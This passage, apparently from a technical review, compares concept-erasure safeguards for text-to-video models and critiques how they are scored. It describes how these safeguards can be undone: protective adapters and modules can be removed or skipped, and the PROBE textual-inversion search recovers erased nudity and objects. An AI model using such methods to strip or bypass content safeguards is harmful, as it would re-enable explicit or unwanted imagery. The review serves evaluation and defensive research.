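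The object results in *CleanVideo* are harder to trust. The paper lists ten scores for how well the unedited CogVideoX-2B draws other objects. After rounding, all ten equal the scores that Xu and colleagues had already published for a different model, AnimateDiff. The paper doesn't explain the match.

CLEAR, the method in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, attaches its module to the text encoder instead. The module is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's dense activation as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. CLEAR compares matched prompts with and without the concept to estimate which features harmless prompts also use. It then subtracts the features specific to the concept from the activation. Training also selects which layer to edit.

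On Wan2.2-5B, CLEAR reduced the nudity rate from 67.3 to 11.1 per cent, compared with 18.6 per cent for T2VUnlearning. Making the subtraction one-fifth stronger cut the rate to 3.2 per cent but nearly halved the score for how well the clips matched their prompts. CLEAR leaves the video network unchanged. Like Liu and Tan's early method, it changes what reaches that network, so the network would keep its abilities when given vectors from somewhere other than the protected encoder.

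### Rewriting weights by formula

Editing a model's weights directly adds no extra module. One such edit is the low-rank refusal vector, by Simone Facchiano and colleagues. According to Li and colleagues, it compares a model's activations on paired safe and unsafe prompts, extracts the direction that separates them and adds the correction to the weights. ICE, by Shristi Das Biswas and colleagues, makes a one-shot edit based on the spectral structure of the weight matrices. Neither method needs the long training that T2VUnlearning requires.

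The first stage of FADE, the method of Li and colleagues, shows how an edit of this kind works. In Wan2.1, text reaches the visual tokens only through the matrices that compute keys and values in cross-attention. Let $W$ be one of those matrices, $c$ the vector for the concept and $c^\star$ the vector for a harmless replacement. Leaving aside a term that protects chosen phrases, the edit looks for a new matrix $W'$ that minimizes

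$$s\,\|W'c - Wc^\star\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W' - W\|^2.$$

The first term makes the matrix respond to the concept as it used to respond to the replacement. The second keeps the new matrix close to the old one. This problem has an exact solution, so the edit requires no training. For a single concept whose vector has length one, the new response is

$$W'c = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + s}\,Wc + \frac{s}{\lambda + s}\,Wc^\star.$$

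If $s$ is twice $\lambda$, two-thirds of the response now comes from the replacement and one-third from the original concept. The response to any vector orthogonal to $c$ is unchanged. Li and colleagues average each concept's vector over several phrasings that involve motion, such as a parachute drifting, because a noun alone misses many of the ways a video prompt can refer to the concept. A single calculation covers all the concepts and takes about a minute.

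On its own, this edit leaves the concepts largely visible in the clips. It changes only how the text affects the picture, and even that change can leave part of the old response in place.

Facchiano and colleagues developed the refusal vector for Open-Sora 2.0, which processes text tokens in separate layers, and edited those layers. Wan2.1 has no such layers, so the edit has to go elsewhere. Testing the refusal vector on Wan2.1 therefore means testing an adapted version, and a poor result would be weak evidence about how the original performs on Open-Sora 2.0.

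### FADE's adapters and router

FADE follows the weight edit with one adapter per concept. Each adapter has two branches:

$$\Delta W x = B_0 D_0 x + B_1\big(\phi(f, t) \odot D_1 x\big)$$

The first branch is an ordinary low-rank adapter. The second varies with the frame's position $f$ in the clip and the denoising step $t$, through a network $\phi$ with 290 parameters. Training uses the same kind of reversed target as T2VUnlearning, but starts from the model already edited in the first stage. To counter frame reactivation, it adds a penalty on the few frames in which most of the concept remains. It also includes prompts for all the other erased concepts, and the adapter must change nothing on these. Each adapter takes about four hours to train on a single data-centre graphics card.

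A router sets the strength of each adapter from the prompt. It compares every token of the prompt with every token of the concept's name, using the text encoder's vectors, and takes the highest similarity, $m$. The strength is

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(m - \tau)/T}},$$

with a threshold $\tau$ and a temperature $T$ chosen separately for each concept. For "church", $\tau$ is 0.336 and $T$ is 0.020. A similarity of 0.376 gives a strength of 0.88, and a similarity of 0.296 gives 0.12. Below about 0.277 the adapter switches off altogether. The router uses the closest pair of tokens because comparing whole prompts blurred the concept into its surroundings. The price is some false alarms, since "an English garden" can switch on the adapter for English springer spaniels.

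Both stages of FADE contribute. Adapters trained without the weight edit left recognition at 17.1 per cent on the object test, compared with 4.9 per cent for the full method. A single adapter trained on all 16 concepts, without a router, left only 1.8 per cent but severely degraded video quality. Its Fréchet video distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated clips are from those of real ones, was 729, compared with 159 for FADE and 147 for the unedited model.

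The erasure also depends on the router. If a prompt describes a church without any token close enough to "church", no adapter runs, and the weight edit alone leaves the concepts largely visible. Li and colleagues report that FADE resisted four existing sets of adversarial prompts for nudity better than competing methods did, but they didn't test attacks designed against the router.

### Why the scores disagree

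The table's Wan2.1 column comes from Li and colleagues, who compared FADE with other methods on the smallest Wan2.1 model, erasing ten object classes at once and scoring nine of them. The Wan2.2 and CogVideoX columns come from *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, and the AnimateDiff column comes from Xu and colleagues. Each figure is the average recognition rate for erased objects on a video model, as a percentage, so lower is better. The tests used different prompts and scoring rules, so comparisons are safest within a column.

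| Method | Wan2.1-1.3B | Wan2.2-5B | CogVideoX-2B | AnimateDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 77.8 | 61.8 | 56.2 | 77.4 |
| Negative prompt | – | 54.3 | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| SAFREE | 52.6 | 28.1 | 14.6 | 45.0 |
| VideoEraser | 15.5 | – | – | 3.5 |
| CLEAR | – | 12.8 | 7.1 | – |
| Refusal vector | 60.1 | – | – | – |
| T2VUnlearning | 65.7 | 24.5 | 7.4 | – |
| FADE | 4.9 | – | – | – |

In every column, the best method was developed by the people who ran the test. This can happen without cheating, because researchers know how to tune their own method and usually choose models and tasks that suit it. FADE's score is probably sound, since ratings by a vision-language model and by humans nearly matched the classifier's result. Those checks also covered the unedited model, the refusal vector and VideoEraser, but not T2VUnlearning.

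T2VUnlearning's score on Wan2.1 is the most surprising in the table. More than four-fifths of the original recognition remained in the FADE comparison, but only about a tenth remained in Ye and colleagues' own test on CogVideoX-2B. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* nearly reproduces the CogVideoX-2B result, with about an eighth remaining on the same model.

The change of model explains part of the gap. T2VUnlearning was built for networks that process text and video tokens together, and its localization term relies on the attention in those networks. Wan keeps the text separate. In the independent test on Wan2.2-5B, about two-fifths of the original recognition remained, but the results varied widely by object. Recognition of golf balls fell from 100 to 0.8 per cent, while recognition of gas pumps fell only from 79.8 to 71.8 per cent. The method can evidently work very well on a Wan model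 for some objects, but in the FADE comparison recognition of golf balls stayed at 89.7 per cent, so the architecture can't be the whole explanation.

Erasing many concepts at once is another likely cause. Ye and colleagues erased one class at a time, using T2VUnlearning's strongest setting and no preservation term. Li and colleagues erased all the classes from one model but don't say how they trained T2VUnlearning for several concepts, how they adapted it to Wan or what strength they used. T2VUnlearning also did poorly when Liao and colleagues erased five classes together from CogVideoX-2B, leaving 32.1 per cent. That test is weak support because it reuses some of their doubtful baseline figures.

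It seems less likely that the setting was too weak, because T2VUnlearning raised the Fréchet video distance on Wan2.1 by 46.5 per cent, more than any other video method in the comparison. It damaged the clips considerably while barely affecting the target concept, as one might expect if the adapters had been badly combined or badly fitted to the network.

VideoEraser did well in Li and colleagues' tests on a model that its developers had not used, so they did not run every rival method badly. They could have settled much of the question about T2VUnlearning by testing it on CogVideoX-2B, where it is known to work. They tested FADE on that model, but compared it only with VideoEraser and the refusal vector. Their comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that T2VUnlearning, as they ran it, failed on Wan2.1 with many concepts, and it doesn't overturn the earlier results on CogVideoX.

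### Leaving the safeguard out

These scores apply only while the safeguard is running. Negative prompts, SAFREE and VideoEraser exist only in the program that runs the model. They leave the model's weights unchanged, so a user who loads the weights into a different program may lose the protection without noticing. A user with no interest in the erased concept might also turn the safeguard off to save time. Liao and colleagues found that a batch of clips took 43 minutes to generate on the unprotected model, 57 with VideoEraser and 64 with SAFREE.

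CleanVideo and CLEAR add separately trained modules to the original network and leave its weights unchanged. Like FADE's adapters, these modules can't be merged into the weights, because CleanVideo's gates change with the prompt, the frame and the denoising step, and CLEAR's features switch on and off with the input. Adapting in this way makes the methods precise, but it also means the modules stay separate and can be removed.

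As published, FADE is just as easy to undo, although editing the weights makes it look more permanent. Its adapters and router are separate parts, and the 16 adapters take up 18.4 megabytes, compared with 2.6 gigabytes for the network. To protect fine texture, FADE blends the edited matrices with the original ones late in denoising, so the program needs both sets. Anyone who received the complete system would therefore also receive the weights that the edit was supposed to replace. A developer could ship only the edited matrices, but that would be a different method, without the blending that was tested. If the adapters were missing too, most of the erasure would be gone.

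T2VUnlearning could be either a removable attachment or a lasting change to the model. Li and colleagues class it with the methods that change a model's parameters persistently. But Ye and colleagues train it as adapters inserted into a frozen network, and the change persists only if the developer can merge those adapters and publishes the merged weights. Liao and colleagues timed a version that took 52 minutes on a batch the original model finished in 43. Merged weights would have run at the original speed, so the adapters were probably still separate, and a user could have left them out.

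Edits such as the refusal vector and ICE differ from attached safeguards because the published weight matrix already contains the change. Someone who has only that matrix cannot detach the edit and must recover the concept by searching for inputs or by further training. This is an advantage for a model that its developer edits before the first release, but it adds little protection for Wan2.1, whose original weights are public. It also does not show that the concept has left the network, since a merged edit can change only the path from one word to the concept.

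Liao and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their recovery tests, which they ran on CogVideoX-2B after erasing nudity. They took 100 prompts that had produced a lot of nudity in the original model and tried two existing attacks. One searches for better prompts, and the other exploits directions inside the model associated with the concept. The figures are percentages of unsafe clips.

| Attack | Unprotected | SAFREE | VideoEraser | T2VUnlearning | CleanVideo |
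|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt search | 47 | 38 | 31 | 27 | 22 |
| Internal directions | 61 | 47 | 42 | 33 | 28 |

CleanVideo has the lowest rates, but it leads T2VUnlearning by only five points in each test, and with 100 prompts a gap that small could easily be chance. More importantly, the attacks removed much of its protection. CleanVideo eliminated more than nine-tenths of the unprotected model's unsafe clips on the ordinary SafeSora prompts, but little more than half under attack. The prompts differ between the two tests, and Liao and colleagues don't give the rates for these 100 prompts without an attack, so a recovered share can't be calculated. The prompt search may also have been weak, since it drew unsafe clips from the unprotected model less than half the time, even though the prompts had been chosen because they produced nudity in that model.

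Liao and colleagues call this a white-box evaluation, but they did not let the attacker change the protected pipeline, only use information from inside it. They state that the results don't imply security against someone who can remove the module from the code. The restriction also excludes attacks that force the gates shut or train the weights further.

Few real adversaries fit that description. A customer of a hosted service can't see inside the model, and a person who has downloaded it can also modify it. The condition also excludes ordinary customisation. A hobbyist who fine-tunes the network on a new character, then shares the result without CleanVideo's module, has released an unprotected model without trying to recover nudity.

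## Measuring whether a concept is gone from a video

To score an erasure, researchers prompt the model for the erased concept, run a detector on every frame and average the results. Papers on video models differ in what the detector counts as the concept and in how researchers combine the results across frames, and either choice can roughly double or halve the score.

### What counts as nudity

The usual detector for nudity is NudeNet, which finds body parts in a frame and gives each one a label and a confidence score. Its labels for exposed skin cover genitals, breasts and buttocks, but also armpits, bellies and feet, so it can flag a swimmer in a swimsuit.

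Xie and colleagues counted detections by label in clips from CogVideoX-2B, before and after three kinds of erasure. The table groups their counts.

| NudeNet labels | Unedited | Negative prompt | SAFREE | T2VUnlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genitals, female breasts, buttocks | 1,879 | 1,185 | 1,035 | 649 |
| Male breasts | 75 | 70 | 78 | 8 |
| Armpits, bellies, feet | 2,381 | 2,135 | 1,272 | 778 |

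Armpits, bellies and feet make up 55 per cent of the detections in the unedited model's clips. For SAFREE and T2VUnlearning, the choice of which labels to count barely affects the measured reduction, because explicit and harmless detections fell by similar proportions. The choice matters more for the negative prompt, which cut explicit detections by 37 per cent but harmless ones by only 10 per cent.

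Counting the harmless labels also penalises good replacements. Even if CleanVideo put every naked swimmer in a swimsuit, the clips would still count as failures because they show bare feet and armpits.

It is hard to tell which labels a given paper counts. Ye and colleagues count frames with any "nudity-related" label, so it is unclear whether feet qualify. Li and colleagues report the share of frames that NudeNet flags but don't list the labels.

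Xie and colleagues don't say which labels count towards their nudity rate either, but their figures show that it must include harmless ones. They report a rate of 56.08 per cent for the unedited CogVideoX-5B. Their rates for this model fit a test of 100 clips with 25 frames each, so NudeNet flagged about 1,402 of 2,500 frames. Yet they list only 1,173 detections of genitals, breasts and buttocks, male breasts included. Even if each detection came from a different frame, NudeNet must have flagged more than 200 frames for something milder. After T2VUnlearning, the rate fell to 11.12 per cent, or 278 frames, but there were only 152 explicit detections. If both sets of figures cover the same clips, a rate based on explicit labels alone would be at most 6.1 per cent.

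The CleanVideo tests seem to count nudity more narrowly than Ye and colleagues do. On the Ring-A-Bell prompts, Ye and colleagues found nudity in 42.5 per cent of the frames from the unedited CogVideoX-5B, while Liao and colleagues found it in 39.9 per cent of the clips. For HunyuanVideo, the figures were 69.9 per cent of frames and 61.6 per cent of clips. With the same detector and the same clips, the share of clips could not be lower than the share of frames, because a clip with nudity in only half its frames still counts as a whole clip. Fewer labels or a higher confidence threshold in the CleanVideo tests would explain the difference, although different prompts or random seeds may also have contributed.

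FADE, by contrast, seems to count nudity broadly. Its nudity test uses I2P, a collection of prompts that also has categories for violence and hate. NudeNet flagged 79 per cent of the frames that the unedited CogVideoX-2B generated from these prompts, compared with 57.1 per cent when Ye and colleagues gave the same model prompts written to describe nudity. The 19 per cent of frames that NudeNet still flagged after FADE was applied to Wan2.1 may therefore include many that aren't explicit.

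NudeNet can also misidentify what it detects. In the CogVideoX-2B clips, detections of male genitals rose from 13 before erasure to 56 with T2VUnlearning and 86 with SAFREE. The models may have generated more naked men after erasure, but NudeNet is at least as likely to have misclassified malformed bodies.

### Recognising objects and styles

For objects, most papers use ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Ye and colleagues and Xie and colleagues check whether the erased class is the classifier's top label for a frame, or among its top five. The two measures can give quite different results. In Xie and colleagues' tests, T2VUnlearning cut the top-label rate on CogVideoX-2B by 87 per cent, but the top-five rate by only 63 per cent, from 71.9 to 26.4. A picture can change just enough for another label to rank first while a person would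 still recognise the object, as with the churches that Ye and colleagues erased.

As with cassette players, the classifier rarely recognises English springer spaniels in the unedited model's videos. It identified them in 10.6 per cent of frames before erasure and 11.5 per cent with a negative prompt. Scores for the unedited model also vary between tests. The unedited CogVideoX-2B averaged 78.4 per cent on the ten object classes in Ye and colleagues' test but 56.2 per cent in Xie and colleagues' test, so a score after erasure means little without the unedited score from the same test.

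Li and colleagues restricted the classifier to the ten classes in their benchmark. It divides all its confidence among those ten whatever the frame shows, so it may count a pickup truck as a garbage truck because no other class is closer. A restricted classifier can also miss partial or unusual depictions. To check its results, they used a vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, to detect whether the object was present in each frame. They also had people rate shuffled clips from 0 to 4 without knowing which method had produced them. The three measures agreed to within about four percentage points, which supports the classifier's scores on these objects but is not evidence that NudeNet is accurate.

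Vision-language models can judge things that no ready-made classifier covers, but their answers depend on how the question is framed. To test whether painters' styles had been erased, Liao and colleagues showed frames to GPT-4o and asked it to pick the artist from a list. Unless the list includes "none of these", GPT-4o has to name a painter even for a frame in no particular style. With five painters to choose from, random guessing would score 20 per cent, so CleanVideo's 23.0 per cent on HunyuanVideo might be close to the lowest score the test allows.

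Another measure, CLIP similarity, compares a numerical summary of the frame with one of a text description. It needs no list of classes, but no fixed score means "absent", and the score sometimes rises when the concept is recognised less often. On CogVideoX-2B, a negative prompt cut recognition of gas pumps from 79.1 to 21.2 per cent, but the similarity score rose from 0.139 to 0.144. Xie and colleagues use CLIP similarity as a check that doesn't depend on a detector, but a difference of 0.01 is weak evidence either way.

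Human raters are the best judges of whether a distorted shape still looks like a church, but they don't always agree. In the object tests by Xie and colleagues, agreement between raters was 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A person who gives one rating to a whole clip may also miss something that appears in only three frames, which last less than a fifth of a second in an 81-frame, five-second clip.

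### A few bad frames in a clean clip

Automatic scores can hide such a flash too. Suppose that a judge gives three frames of an 81-frame clip a score of 0.90 for the erased concept and the other 78 a score of 0.02. The clip mean is

$$\frac{3 \times 0.90 + 78 \times 0.02}{81} \approx 0.05,$$

which looks like a successful erasure, although the concept is plainly visible in three frames. To expose this failure, known as frame reactivation, Li and colleagues subtract the clip mean from the score of the worst frame:

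$$\text{gap} = \max_f s_f - \frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F} s_f$$

Here $s_f$ is the judge's score for frame $f$, and $F$ is the number of frames. In the example the peak is 0.90 and the gap is about 0.85.

The gap is useful only alongside the mean or the peak. A model that shows a garbage truck clearly in every frame has a gap near zero, and so does a model that never shows one.

Li and colleagues report the gap for four versions of FADE on Wan2.1. The figures below are percentages or percentage points, and the last column is the sum of the first two.

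| Version of FADE | Clip mean | Gap | Average peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| No frame conditioning | 4.2 | 8.5 | 12.7 |
| No weight edit | 17.1 | 8.2 | 25.3 |
| One adapter, no router | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Without frame conditioning, FADE's adapters suppress every frame equally. Removing the conditioning slightly improved the mean but tripled the gap, so a developer who looked only at the mean would have picked the version with the worse flashes. The single adapter has the best figures in every column because it ruined the model, so both the peak and the mean need to be read alongside a check on video quality.

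An average gap of 8.5 points is much smaller than the 85 points in the example. It could come from a flash that strong in about one clip in ten, or from a small rise in most clips that no viewer would notice. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of treating frames differently, because the part that Li and colleagues removed responds to the denoising step as well as to the frame. They tested versions that respond to only one of the two, but don't report the gap for them.

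The evidence that other methods suffer from frame reactivation is weaker. Li and colleagues show a parachute returning partway through a clip despite the refusal vector, and a spaniel returning despite VideoEraser. These are single examples, and without gap scores for the other methods, we can't tell how common the problem is.

### Do concepts creep back as a clip goes on?

Xie and colleagues make a stronger claim about time, that concepts suppressed in early frames progressively resurface later in the clip. To look for this, they average the detector's score at each frame position over many clips:

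$$R(j) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d\big(I_j^{(k)}\big)$$

$I_j^{(k)}$ is frame $j$ of clip $k$, $d$ is the detector's score and $K$ is the number of clips. If a concept gradually returned, the curve would rise from the first frame to the last. Curves were plotted for erased models both under ordinary prompts and after frozen-weight probing.

The main object curve, for parachutes in 17-frame clips from CogVideoX-2B, doesn't climb steadily. With negative prompts and SAFREE, the score jumps up and down even under ordinary prompts, and after probing it peaks in early and middle frames, such as 3, 9 and 11. With T2VUnlearning, it stays flat and close to zero. The parachute therefore flickers under the two weaker methods. If it were returning progressively, the scores would be highest in the last frames.

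The nudity curves are nearly flat over the clip. With a negative prompt on CogVideoX-2B, the average score is 0.257 and its variance across frames is about 0.0001. Xie and colleagues describe a gradual upward trend for negative prompts and SAFREE, but even if a steady climb accounted for all of that variance, the score would rise by only about 0.035 from start to finish. Probing has a larger effect, raising the average to 0.315 while the curve stays almost flat.

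Curves for the faces of real people are also flat, with a variance of 0.0004 or less after erasure. Xie and colleagues suggest this is because a face occupies a small region, so the clothes and background can't restore it once the erasure has disrupted it. A simpler explanation is that a short clip usually shows the same person throughout.

Flat curves are evidence against a gradual return, at least in clips of 17 to 49 frames, but not against frame reactivation, because $R(j)$ averages over clips. If each of a hundred clips had a three-frame flash at a random moment, the flashes would spread out over the curve and leave it nearly flat. Xie and colleagues take the low variance to mean that nudity leaks continuously and not in isolated frames, but that conclusion would require scores for individual clips.

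### Counting clips instead of frames

CleanVideo's any-frame criterion applies to individual clips, and a clip fails if even one frame is flagged. This gives a higher failure rate than averaging over frames. After Liao and colleagues erased objects from CogVideoX-2B, the classifier found the erased object in 1.4 per cent of frames. Under the any-frame criterion, between 8 and 17 per cent of clips failed, depending on which of three models generated them. If both tests used similar clips, the object was present in less than a fifth of the frames of a typical failed clip. These numbers should be treated with some caution because the baseline scores in the same paper's object tests are doubtful.

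The paper's results for painters' styles are harder to reconcile. GPT-4o recognised the erased style in 23.0 to 36.4 per cent of frames, but only 6 to 14 per cent of clips failed the any-frame test. That test is stricter, so it can't give the lower figure if the clips and the judge are the same. The two sets of results must therefore differ in some other way.

Any-frame scores are also very sensitive to a detector's mistakes. If a detector wrongly flagged one harmless frame in a hundred, and its errors were independent, it would fail 22 per cent of harmless 25-frame clips and 56 per cent of harmless 81-frame clips. Errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so the real figures would be lower, but longer clips would still fail more often. The peak score has the same weakness. A fair comparison needs clips of equal length and a measurement of how often harmless clips fail.

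For nudity, a strict criterion that counts a video if any frame shows it is worth that trouble, because anyone can save a single frame as a still image, and a viewer who never asked for nudity has seen it even if it lasts a moment. The average share of frames showing nudity is still useful, however. T2VUnlearning left nudity in 12.7 per cent of HunyuanVideo's frames, which could mean a few frames in every clip or one clip in eight that is explicit throughout. The any-frame rate would be 100 per cent in the first case and about 13 per cent in the second. But the second is worse if the user wants an explicit video, because ten attempts would produce at least one about three-quarters of the time.

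For a real person's likeness, the peak score matters because one recognisable frame is enough to make a fake photograph. A fake speech needs the face to stay recognisable for several seconds, so the longest unbroken stretch matters too, and neither the peak nor the mean measures it. For a garbage truck or a painter's style, a three-frame flash is little more than a visual glitch, so the clip mean is usually good enough.

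## Recovering a concept while the weights stay fixed

Detectors can only score the clips that a model generates from the prompts a tester chose. Some other input might still bring the concept back. PROBE, the diagnostic that Xie and colleagues built for video models with erased concepts, searches for such an input without changing the model's weights.

### A made-up word

Anyone who runs a model can give its text encoder a vector that belongs to no real word. *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022) used such vectors to personalise image models, a technique called textual inversion. A user with a few pictures of a particular cat adds a made-up word to the vocabulary, and a program adjusts that word's vector until the frozen model can reproduce the pictures. The user can then include the word in ordinary prompts.

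In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) tested the technique against seven erasure methods for the image model Stable Diffusion and recovered erased concepts under all seven.

PROBE applies the idea to video. Xie and colleagues generated reference clips of each concept with the unerased model, then fitted a made-up word that helps the erased model reproduce those clips. They put the word into test prompts and scored the new clips with the usual detectors. They could then compare detection rates for the original model, the erased model, and the erased model with the fitted word. The tester needs the weights but doesn't need to know how the developer erased the concept.

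When the concept was nudity, PROBE's search took about seven hours on an H100, a modern data-centre chip, with each of the larger models, and about ten hours with the smaller CogVideoX model. Ten hours is several times as long as T2VUnlearning needs to erase a concept. As long as the original weights are free to download, PROBE is useful mainly for finding out what an erasure did.

### Keeping the search on the concept

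The first of the search's two objectives comes from textual inversion. A program adds noise to a reference clip, the erased model estimates that noise with the made-up word as its prompt, and the program adjusts the word to reduce the error in the estimate.

Xie and colleagues worry that this method can learn a word for the wrong thing. Clips of dogs often contain grass and leashes, so a word that meant only "grass and leash" would also reduce the error. They therefore added an alignment objective, which compares the finished clip implied by the model's estimate with the reference clip. A word that produced the grass without the dog should score badly on this comparison.

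That explanation is incomplete, because the reference clip contains the lawn as well as the dog, and matching the clip rewards reproducing both. According to Xie and colleagues' analysis, the two objectives normally push the word in the same direction and differ only in scale. The alignment objective changes how much each noise level counts. If the latent is 0.2 parts clip and 0.98 parts noise, an error in the estimated noise becomes an error about five times as large in the implied clip. With the proportions reversed, it becomes about one-fifth as large. The alignment objective therefore gives more weight to the noisiest steps, which determine the structure of the scene. A dog's body and movement belong to that structure more than blades of grass do, so the extra weight could plausibly help recover the dog, but it can't rule out recovering only the background. Detectors such as NudeNet protect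 against this more reliably, because they don't count background as nudity.

The alignment objective helped in practice. On CogVideoX-2B after T2VUnlearning, adding it raised the nudity rate from 22.16 to 28.90 per cent. The gain was 3.36 points on Wan2.2-5B and 1.04 points on CogVideoX-5B.

### How much nudity came back

The recovered share puts these results on a common scale. It divides the rise after probing by the fall that the erasure had achieved:

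$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{r_{\text{probed}} - r_{\text{erased}}}{r_{\text{original}} - r_{\text{erased}}}$$

T2VUnlearning lowered CogVideoX-2B's nudity rate by 36.51 points, and probing raised it by 9.27 points, so the recovered share is 25 per cent. Xie and colleagues report only the rates, all from video models. The shares in the last column below are calculated from those rates.

| Model | Erasure | Original (%) | Erased (%) | Probed (%) | Recovered share |
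|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | Negative prompt | 56.14 | 42.82 | 56.16 | 100% |
| CogVideoX-2B | SAFREE | 56.14 | 35.16 | 56.16 | 100% |
| CogVideoX-2B | T2VUnlearning | 56.14 | 19.63 | 28.90 | 25% |
| CogVideoX-5B | Negative prompt | 56.08 | 47.08 | 61.76 | 163% |
| CogVideoX-5B | SAFREE | 56.08 | 38.48 | 58.32 | 113% |
| CogVideoX-5B | T2VUnlearning | 56.08 | 11.12 | 12.40 | 3% |
| Wan2.2-5B | Negative prompt | 67.28 | 56.12 | 65.28 | 82% |
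| Wan2.2-5B | SAFREE | 67.28 | 45.76 | 51.68 | 28% |
| Wan2.2-5B | T2VUnlearning | 67.28 | 18.64 | 31.28 | 26% |

The high shares for negative prompts and SAFREE are expected, since both run on the original network. For these two methods, PROBE tests whether a new word can bypass the safeguard. Only the T2VUnlearning rows are evidence about whether training removed anything from a network.

In those rows, about three-quarters of the erasure survived on two models and nearly all of it on the third. Xie and colleagues conclude that an erasure is more robust the deeper it reaches into the model, from the prompt to the activations to the weights. The final nudity rates fit that order on all three models, but the amounts recovered do not. On Wan2.2-5B, probing raised T2VUnlearning's rate by 12.64 points, more than it raised the rates for negative prompts (9.16) or SAFREE (5.92). With only one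 method at each depth, the experiment also can't separate the effect of depth from other differences between the methods.

They also suggest that flow matching may explain why more nudity returned on Wan2.2-5B than on the CogVideoX models. But the recovered share on Wan2.2-5B is almost the same as on CogVideoX-2B, which doesn't use flow matching, so the result that needs explaining is CogVideoX-5B's.

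Counts of body parts provide a check on the rates. NudeNet's detections of genitals, female breasts and buttocks in CogVideoX-2B clips rose from 649 to 955 after probing T2VUnlearning, compared with 1,879 in the unedited model's clips, so probing again recovered 25 per cent of the detections that erasure had removed. The share is 112 per cent for negative prompts but only 43 per cent for SAFREE, far below the 100 per cent in the table. After probing, SAFREE's clips may have had nudity in as many frames as the unedited model's, but less of it in each frame. Oddly, SAFREE and negative prompts also have the same probed rate to two decimal places, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

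On HunyuanVideo, by contrast, the alignment objective weakened recovery. T2VUnlearning cut the model's nudity rate from 78.61 to 16.67 per cent. Probing without the alignment objective raised the rate to 27.78 per cent, a recovered share of 18 per cent, while probing with it raised the rate to only 20.45 per cent, a share of 6 per cent. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the way Tencent trained the model. HunyuanVideo learned to produce the result of classifier-free guidance in a single pass, which they say biases its estimates and makes the two objectives pull the word in opposite directions. They recommend leaving out the alignment objective for such models. The explanation is reasonable but rests on one model. A tester who ran only the standard version of PROBE on HunyuanVideo would have found about a third of the recovery achieved without the alignment objective, and so would have overestimated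 how durable the erasure was.

### Objects, and what people saw

Xie and colleagues also probed ten object classes on CogVideoX-2B. The table shows each score before and after probing, with the recovered share, again calculated from the scores, in brackets.

| Erasure | Classifier's top label (%) | Among its top five (%) | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2 | 71.9 | 1.340 |
| Negative prompt | 25.0 → 35.0 (32%) | 51.4 → 59.8 (41%) | 1.215 → 0.835 |
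| SAFREE | 14.5 → 19.5 (12%) | 27.2 → 34.2 (16%) | 0.660 → 0.790 |
| T2VUnlearning | 7.4 → 10.3 (6%) | 26.4 → 26.6 (under 1%) | 0.695 → 0.515 |

The search recovered much less for objects than for nudity. Even under a negative prompt, the fitted words restored only about a third of the lost recognition. A negative prompt doesn't edit the weights, so the network could still draw all of these objects, and the search must have missed most of what was there. The low T2VUnlearning figures are therefore little evidence that the concepts were removed, since a search this weak would also leave much of a merely suppressed concept unrecovered.

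Recovery varied widely between objects, which the averages don't show. Recognition of gas pumps under a negative prompt rose from 21.2 to 59.1 per cent. After T2VUnlearning, recognition rose from 14.4 to 24.1 per cent for golf balls and from 8.8 to 16.8 per cent for parachutes, and these two classes account for about three-fifths of the method's total rise. Chain saws and garbage trucks stayed at zero. The percentages are consistent with a test of 20 clips per class, each 17 frames long, so the ten-point rise for golf balls would equal about two clips' worth of frames.

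The human ratings are a bigger problem, because they fell after probing for two of the three methods. Under a negative prompt, the classifier recognised the objects more often after probing, but the raters' average score dropped by almost a third. Before probing, the raters had scored those clips nearly as high as the unedited model's, so they had seen little erasure to undo. Xie and colleagues respond that automatic scores and human judgment often diverge and may capture different aspects of what remains. Even if so, the classifier's small gains are poor evidence that an object came back when people are less able to see it after its supposed recovery.

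For nudity, the ratings agree better with NudeNet, though not in every case. On Wan2.2-5B, the average rating for SAFREE rose from 0.70 to 1.27, slightly above the original model's 1.25. On CogVideoX-5B under a negative prompt, the average rating fell from 1.42 to 1.31 while the nudity rate rose by almost 15 points. Agreement between raters on the Wan2.2-5B clips was about 0.34, as modest as it had been for objects. The rating scale is unclear, because Xie and colleagues describe the judgments as binary, but yes-or-no answers scored 0 and 1 can't average more than 1.

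### What the fitted word could supply

Xie and colleagues conclude that any concept that returns was still in the frozen weights, which assumes that the made-up word didn't supply it. Some descriptions of textual inversion suggest that it does. *Controllable Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) presents the technique as a way to introduce a concept that the image model did not originally contain. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), an erasure benchmark for image models, describes users as injecting concepts from a few reference images.

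A few word vectors contain far too few numbers to store a video clip, but they can select a new combination of things the model already draws. A particular cat may be new to a model that can draw fur, ears and markings well. Similarly, an erased model might have lost nudity as a single concept and still combine bare skin, bodies and poses when given the right vector. Whether the concept survived or is reassembled this way hardly matters to someone worried about misuse, because the model generates nudity without further training in both cases. But the possibility of reassembly weakens the inference that the erased concept remained intact in the weights.

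The natural control is to fit a word for something the model never learned. Pham and colleagues did this with image models and found that textual inversion worked much worse for concepts that were probably missing from Stable Diffusion's training data. They also trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out for the second, and the fitted word again did much worse on the missing digit. This supports attributing the recovered concept to the weights, although it doesn't rule out some contribution from the fitted word itself. Xie and colleagues report no such control for video. The tench would make a good one because the unedited Wan2.1 can't draw it.

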